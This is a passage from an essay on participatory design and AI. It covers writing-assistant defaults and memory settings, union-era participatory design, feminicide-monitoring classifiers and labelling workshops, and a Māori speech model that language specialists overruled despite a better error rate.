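| Grandmother | 10% | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Someone else | 15% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | | 6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4 |

Showing three suggestions is fastest on average. It helps users whose fathers or grandmothers cooked, but it is worse for everyone whose household is still missing, because they now read three wrong descriptions of their family instead of one. Waiting is slower on average than either kind of suggestion, and it adds three seconds for the largest group. But it is faster for everybody than having no suggestions, and nobody has to correct the assistant about who cooked.

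The figures are invented and would be different for slower readers, but they show that "offer more options" and "stop assuming" are different remedies that help different people. The team decides to wait when a sentence is about to name a family member, and to show three suggestions where a poor fit matters less, such as ways to end an email. Waiting also makes it easier to keep the rule about the user whose mother died, since the assistant won't mention her mother unless she does.

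A direct question, such as "Who cooked?", would serve the same purpose but interrupt more. It makes sense when the user has asked for a whole email and the software would otherwise have to make up who cooked. The interface that Wagman and Parks criticise, in which a person gives an order and a machine instantly obeys, works badly here. A short order leaves out most details, and the software fills them in with its defaults.

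To test the new designs, the company could repeat the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with Indian and American writers, adding groups who use those designs. If Indian writers still shift towards American phrasing with them, the designs haven't solved that problem.

### Saying whose usage a correction follows

The assistant also corrects English. If a manager in Pune writes "Can we prepone the meeting?", meaning move it to an earlier time, the old version underlines "prepone" in red, as it would a typing error. The rebuilt version doesn't mark the word. If the manager asks about it, the assistant explains that the verb is common in Indian English but may be unfamiliar to readers elsewhere, and suggests "bring forward".

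Both versions contain a norm, but the second shows users whose norm it is, so they can decide whether it suits their reader. To write these notes, the company has to pay people who know each variety of English well, and the notes will sometimes be wrong or out of date. A note also won't stop a recipient from thinking less of people who write "prepone". Someone applying for a job abroad may want every such word replaced, and a designer who refused to help would be harming the applicant to defend Indian English.

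Going further and tailoring suggestions to what the software can guess about a user, such as offering jollof rice instead of a roast to someone called Okonkwo, would mean judging people by their ethnicity. Suppose grandmothers cook in 55 per cent of families in some community, and the assistant therefore suggests a grandmother to every user from it. The suggestion will be wrong for 45 per cent of them. Rettberg and Wigers found something similar when they asked for stories by nationality and got fjords for Norway.

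Asking users to declare an identity doesn't solve this, because the assistant can't tell from a box marked "Nigerian" who cooked on Sunday. The team's rule is to use what people have written about their own lives, not what is typical of a group they seem to belong to. Under this rule, the assistant takes longer to become useful to a new user but is less likely to insult anyone.

### Two users who want different defaults

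To follow that rule across several emails, the assistant needs memory. Leah has two fathers and would like the assistant to remember her family, because she has arthritis and every word she doesn't have to type helps. Marc also has two fathers, but he writes from a computer at work, shares his screen in meetings and hasn't told his colleagues. If they saw the assistant suggest "my dads", it could do him serious harm.

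Klein and D'Ignazio call this kind of difficulty the "paradox of exposure", in which the people who stand to gain most from being counted also face the most danger from it. Leah and Marc belong to the same group, so giving that group more weight doesn't help the team choose. Having memory on by default benefits Leah but puts Marc at risk, while having it off makes Marc safer but leaves Leah to find a setting that many users never open.

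The team turns memory off by default because Leah can turn it on, but Marc can't take back what his colleagues have read. To make this easier for Leah, the assistant asks every new user whether it should remember details from their emails, without mentioning families, and lets her view and delete what it has stored. She still has to do more than she would if the team had designed only for her.

The team also wants only the user to control whether memory is turned on. Marc's employer pays for the software and would rather turn memory on for the whole office, because the assistant saves more time with it on. A good data statement and a well-designed settings page won't help the team much if the company's sales department agrees with the employer.

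## Who decides: participation, workplace power and refusal

So far nobody has asked Marc whether his employer should be able to turn on the assistant's memory. People in his position can have four degrees of authority over a system:

- **Being consulted.** The company asks Marc what he thinks about memory and then does as it likes.
- **Contributing.** Marc rates suggestions, or lets the company train the assistant on his emails. He affects the result, but other people choose the questions.
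- **Sharing decisions.** Marc and his colleagues agree with the company on what the assistant may remember, and neither side can change the agreement alone.
- **Being able to say no.** Marc can keep memory off, or the staff can keep the assistant out of the office.

People can refuse a product without having had any influence on its design, and rating thousands of suggestions may not give someone the power to refuse anything.

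### What the unions gained

Participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help make decisions about it, began in Scandinavian workplaces. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members investigated planned computer systems for themselves. Unions and employers then reached agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems and a representative to deal with those systems. In the 1980s, typographers in the Nordic UTOPIA project tried out page layout on mock-ups so they could say what they needed before anyone built the machine.

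*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to AI. Most of the team works at Aarhus University, in the city that hosts the critical computing conferences. The paper carries over five principles: designers should learn the job while workers learn what the technology can do; nobody should treat one technical future as inevitable; new tools should fit the tools people already use; communities, as well as individuals, should gain control over their tools; and people with less power should have a say when interests conflict.

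In one case described by Elmqvist and colleagues, quality inspectors at LEGO helped design a system that recognises a brick and shows where to measure it. Workshops showed that many errors came from bricks that look almost symmetrical. The inspectors rejected augmented-reality glasses, and experiments led to a display built into the table. But the researchers alone chose the AI methods, and Elmqvist and colleagues concede that the case has "no deep democracy aspects".

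School pupils in another project had more influence over the model itself. They labelled the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, argued about the labels, and used them to train a language model. Farmers working with a weather company had less influence. They chose where to put the stations and got the company to redraw its maps, but the company owned the stations and the data.

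The principles of participation have spread further than the power to bargain over AI systems. Elmqvist and colleagues report that collective agreements today contain almost nothing about how AI systems are designed. Under European data protection law, organisations must seek the views of people affected by high-risk data processing only "where appropriate", and the organisations decide when that is. When participation depends on an invitation, the organisation can stop inviting people.

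### Classifiers for activists who count killings

Official records of feminicide are patchy. Activists across the Americas therefore compile their own from news reports, which can mean reading a dozen accounts of the same death. The project Data Against Feminicide set out to make this easier. *Human-Centered Computing and Feminicide Counterdata Science* describes interviews with 21 monitoring groups, followed by a design process with activists that led to two tools. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, explain how one of them, an email alert, works:

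1. Every day the software searches online news for a group's keywords in the region it covers.
2. A classifier scores how relevant each story is, and the software drops stories below a threshold, normally 0.75.
3. The software groups stories that seem to concern the same death, using their titles, dates and the names in them.
4. The activists receive links by email and decide what to record.

Twenty-six groups were using the alerts at the time of the report. One of them, Women Count USA, had a search that matched about 15,000 stories a day in its main news source. The classifier kept 0.94 per cent of the stories it was given, or roughly 140 out of 15,000. Dawn Wilcox, who works on the project, reported finding 38 cases in one week from sources she had never seen before. There is good evidence, then, that the tool saves work and finds cases. But Bhargava and colleagues don't report how many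 relevant stories the classifier threw away, so there is no evidence about how many deaths it misses.

The general English classifier did badly for American groups that record killings of trans people, Black women or Indigenous women. Journalists often leave out a victim's race and misgender trans victims, and software can't recover details missing from an article. The researchers responded by training separate models. To find women killed by police, for example, they trained one model to recognise police violence and another, using only those stories, to pick out the feminicides. In early tests, a much larger share of the results was relevant. *Gender Shades* had shown how an average can hide a failure for one group. In this project, the groups recording the killings noticed such a failure and could get a different model.

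Harini Suresh and colleagues wanted feminist methods to shape such tools from the start. In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, they criticize much fairness research for auditing flawed systems after they are built. The activists helped decide what the alerts were for and could stop using the system, but they couldn't repair it, and researchers at two American universities owned the servers. When Media Cloud, the archive that supplied most of the news, broke down around the end of 2021, the alerts delivered nothing for more than three months.

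### Agreeing on labels for the news

Some of the same researchers later moved from finding news about feminicide to assessing how journalists cover it. Gao and colleagues drafted a list of good practices, such as explaining the legal process, and bad ones, such as blaming the victim. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries used the list to label articles and rewrote it as they went.

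Fifty people came to the first workshop, which ran in three languages. The list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. Spanish speakers read this as "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse such murders. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact place of a killing. The organisers therefore held the next workshops separately in Spanish and English, in rooms of three to five people.

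The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, agreed on a working list. They pointed out, for instance, that mentioning "machete blows" can stigmatise people in the Caribbean, and they revised a category to cover details that hint at class. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and found it much harder to agree on anything so specific. Only 14 people attended the English workshop, so the difficulty came from their different circumstances rather than the size of the group.

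Participants in these later workshops got $60, or $100 if they led a discussion. Afterwards, 28 of them continued labelling at home, averaging 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in all. Someone who labelled 15 articles earned between $90 and $190, which is $6 to $13 an article. The researchers set these rates themselves. They considered asking the participants about pay, but decided it would burden them with a question that the universities' budgets had largely settled.

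The participants had real authority over the categories but none over the money. They could also question whether there should be any software. One hoped that people would learn enough from making the data that "the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary". Participants in AI projects are rarely free to say this, though it is too early to tell whether the work will improve any journalism.

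### A model that the language specialists could stop

Te Hiku Media, the Māori organisation whose community governs its corpus, began as a radio station in 1990. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, it belongs collectively to five tribes in the far north. To train software that turns spoken Māori into text, it asked the public for recorded speech. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read phrases aloud, producing over 300 hours of speech (NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*).

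Engineers usually judge such software by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as its engineers changed the type of model and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the next version had an even lower rate.

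The old version tended to lose text when a second person started speaking, and the new one did this less. But two or three language specialists who read the transcripts found that the new version no longer transcribed a regional accent correctly. Many native speakers in the north pronounce "wh" as "h". They say "hakamua" for *whakamua* ("forward"), and the software now transcribed this as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

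The error rate could still improve. Suppose the old version made 100 errors in 1,000 words. The new one recovers 40 missing words but splits 10 words in two, and each split counts as two errors, one wrong word and one extra word. The total is now 100 − 40 + 20 = 80 errors, so the rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent even though the software gets worse for the people it was built for.

The specialists wouldn't accept the first fault, and the model stayed out of use. They accepted a second, in which the software confused two small words, because the sentences were still grammatical. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained the software to write "h" whenever a speaker pronounced one. It added about 90 hours of speech with plenty of regional variation and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between languages. The new recordings fixed the accent, and the error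 rate fell further.

This is a better example of authority than any of the workshops, because people who knew the language could overrule a number that the engineers would normally have trusted. These specialists were on the staff, so they didn't depend on being invited to take part. Nine of the eleven people on the data science project were Indigenous.

The tribes' organisation also controls what outsiders can do. Under its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku Media promises to use contributed speech only in line with Māori values and for the good of the language. The tools aren't open to everyone. Te Hiku Media explains in the licence that colonisation held back Māori people's ability to develop their own technology, and argues that open access would let others colonise them again, digitally. *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) reports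 a similar choice in another Māori project, where a researcher named Keegan held back a synthetic Māori voice from public release and is discussing with three tribes how they should look after it.

A licence can't stop a company from training on Māori speech that it finds elsewhere. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* points to the organisation's criticism of OpenAI's speech model, Whisper, on grounds of data sovereignty. Te Hiku also relies on NVIDIA's software and on seven years of government funding that began in 2020. The organisation holds the guardianship, so a speaker who disagreed with some use of the recordings would have to persuade Te Hiku.

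### Whose evidence counts inside AI organisations

Few AI companies give anyone the power that Te Hiku's language specialists have. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 people who work on or campaign about technology, 57 of them men, to find out which ethical concerns their colleagues took seriously. Many regarded ethics as paperwork they had to finish before a release. The only woman on one team had once worked out how to complete the release steps, and she was always the one who had to do them after that.

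Another engineer disliked his company's model cards because somebody else might fill them in differently, and his team was building software to complete them automatically. By Haraway's standard this is backwards, because software that always gives one answer hides differences in how informed people describe a model's risks, and those differences are worth knowing.

A woman of colour working on virtual reality noticed that users saw white hands where their own should be. She asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to operate the system with one hand. She cited research on why diversity helps a product, then mentioned her own experience of seeing the wrong hands. Her colleagues told her that nobody had asked for these features, and in the end they made the hands grey.

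Widder argues that numbers and automation have made ethics respectable in these workplaces while disadvantaging people who speak from experience. The interviews support this account of how it happens, but they can't show how common it is, because Widder recruited people partly through other participants. Her colleagues didn't have to believe her because of who she was, but they should have treated her experience as a reason to check, for example by asking twenty users which hands they wanted.

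Numbers can also help people a company ignores, as *Gender Shades* did, and Widder doesn't want to abandon measurement. He proposes "humble technical practices", meaning measurements accompanied by a clear statement of what they can't show. Te Hiku uses its error rate this way, because nobody there treats it as conclusive.

Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, trace the problem to how computer scientists are trained. Programming requires abstraction, which means keeping some details and leaving out others. They object to abstraction that drops details the task depends on. As students, they had to delete patients whose data were far from the norm, then predict insurance risk from the remaining medical records. They realised that people like them were among those deleted. The assignment asked them to discuss who this might harm and then carry on with the deletion, and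 an automatic marker graded the result.

Deleting unusual records is sometimes right, as when a typing error gives a patient's height as 17 metres. But a rule based only on distance from the average would also delete a patient with a rare disease, whom the insurer will still have to charge. Someone has to look at the records to tell errors from real patients, and the students got no marks for doing so.

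Raman and colleagues describe four things that researchers lose in this way: the voices of people with relevant experience, the original purpose of a project, the differences in power among the people it affects, and their own feelings about the harm. The evidence is their own memories, drawn out in 16 hours of recorded discussion, and doesn't include replies from their teachers. It is best read as a description that other researchers can compare with their own experience. It also bears directly on authority, because when they asked senior colleagues whether some systems should exist, the colleagues advised them to build "ethical" versions.

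### Refusing to build

That advice assumes somebody will build the system, and people who argue for refusal start by questioning this assumption. Better engineering can't fix every harmful purpose. The proposed toilet alarm that guesses people's gender, for example, would do more harm if it worked well. Some tools are also used in ways their makers didn't intend. Raman and colleagues cite research tracing how computer vision work, including projects with harmless aims, fed into surveillance. A critic who joins a project also lends it some respectability, even if the team ignores all their advice.

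The usual objection to refusal is that it leaves the work to people with fewer scruples. If a thoughtful engineer resigns, the company hires a replacement and releases the software a month later with worse labels. This objection has some merit, but it can't be right in general, because it would excuse anyone for doing anything that someone else was willing to do.

Some restorative justice practitioners who distrust AI have found a position between participation and refusal. They bring together people who caused harm and people who suffered it, as an alternative to punishment. For *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine of these practitioners and turned their principles into questions for testing language models, such as whether an answer avoids words like "punishment" and "shame", and whether it recognises when going to court would make matters worse. The researchers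 hadn't yet reported any results, but the practitioners can now reject a model on the basis of their own principles.

This answers the complaint that people who refuse AI get no useful tools. But it doesn't stop a prison from buying a different model, which is the one that matters to many of the people who refuse.

Whether refusal works depends mostly on what the person or group refusing can withhold. A single engineer is usually replaceable. Te Hiku holds thousands of hours of Māori speech that a company would struggle to collect without it, so its refusal to give them away has consequences. Workers who act together are also hard to replace, which is how the Norwegian unions got their agreements. Someone who stays at a company in the hope of improving a system could at least decide in advance what would make her leave, because otherwise she can use that hope to justify staying whatever the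 company does.

### Free labour and decoration

A company can also use participation to appear to have consulted people, holding a workshop and then building what it had already planned. Critics call this "participation-washing", a term that Elmqvist and colleagues take from Mona Sloane and others. Two reviews that they summarise suggest that the danger is real. Fernando Delgado and colleagues found that most participation in AI projects starts after the main technical decisions have been made. Eric Corbett and colleagues found that most projects inform or consult people, and few hand over any control.

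The people consulted may be working unpaid. Turkopticon's designers had a similar problem when they were praised for reviews that workers had written. Even Gao and colleagues, who were very concerned about exploitation, didn't pay anyone for the first workshop. They explain that it was an introduction and that 113 people had registered, which made payment hard to arrange. Both reasons are understandable, but a less scrupulous organiser could also use them to justify not paying people.

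Participation is better judged by what changed because of the participants, and what they could have stopped, than by whether they were paid, since a company can pay well for advice it ignores. The LEGO inspectors, for example, got rid of the glasses. A company that can't name one decision its participants reversed probably included them for appearance.

More participation isn't always better for participants. Reading about murdered women is hard on people. The organisers let people choose how much to do, and only about two thirds of those at the later workshops chose to go on labelling. Most users of an email program are probably best off not participating at all, as long as someone they trust does it for them.

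### Dozens of people and a billion users

All of these projects involved between a handful of people and a few thousand. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users seem to make participation hopeless. Part of the problem is easier than it looks. To find out what share of users hold some opinion, a company needs a random sample, and the margin of error depends on the number of people in the sample (*n*) and hardly at all on how many users there are:

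margin of error ≈ 1 / √*n*

A sample of 1,200 people, one user in a million, gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But if a suggestion harms one user in a thousand, the sample will contain about one such person, whose answer will barely affect the average. The company would have to look for these users deliberately, and to do that it must first know they exist.

A survey also only consults people. It can't produce what the workshops did, a list of categories that people had argued over and could defend. The main obstacle to doing this on a larger scale is finding the people. At the workshops' pace, 100,000 labels would take about 6,500 participants, along with organisers who understood each place well enough to run the discussion. At $13 each, the labels would cost $1.3 million, which is little for a large AI company.

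Work of this kind can grow when it divides naturally into parts. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project in which people without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. Speakers of one language could decide what counted as a good translation without consulting speakers of the others. The defaults of a single model used everywhere don't divide this way, because the same corpus and ratings affect everyone.

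Elmqvist and colleagues mostly confine their proposals to systems that people build on top of the largest models, because training such a model can cost over a billion dollars and they see no realistic way for a community to take part. Communities could still decide much about the systems built on top. Hospital staff, for example, could decide how their assistant is tuned, what hidden instructions it gets, and when it should not answer. They couldn't change what the underlying model had learned about women with chest pain, but they could test for it and refuse the model if it failed.

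Some companies may be tempted to have a language model imitate the people they ought to ask. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a warning against this from William Agnew and others, and Neuman objected to it as ventriloquism. A model imitating Marc can't refuse or be harmed by the result.

The Scandinavian unions had a simpler way to represent large numbers of people. Most members never attended a design meeting but elected people who did, and the agreements bound the employer in every workplace they covered. Governments could do something similar for the largest models by giving elected or appointed representatives access to the companies' tests and the power to hold up a release. Such bodies would be slow, and the companies would try to influence them.

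Representation has another advantage for Marc. If he objected to the assistant's memory in a workshop, he might have to explain why it worries him in front of the colleagues he hasn't told. A union representative could negotiate a rule barring the employer from turning memory on for anyone, and Marc wouldn't have to speak. But most of his colleagues might like having memory on, and a representative who followed the majority would give the employer what it wanted. So the agreement would also have to let each person refuse without giving a reason.
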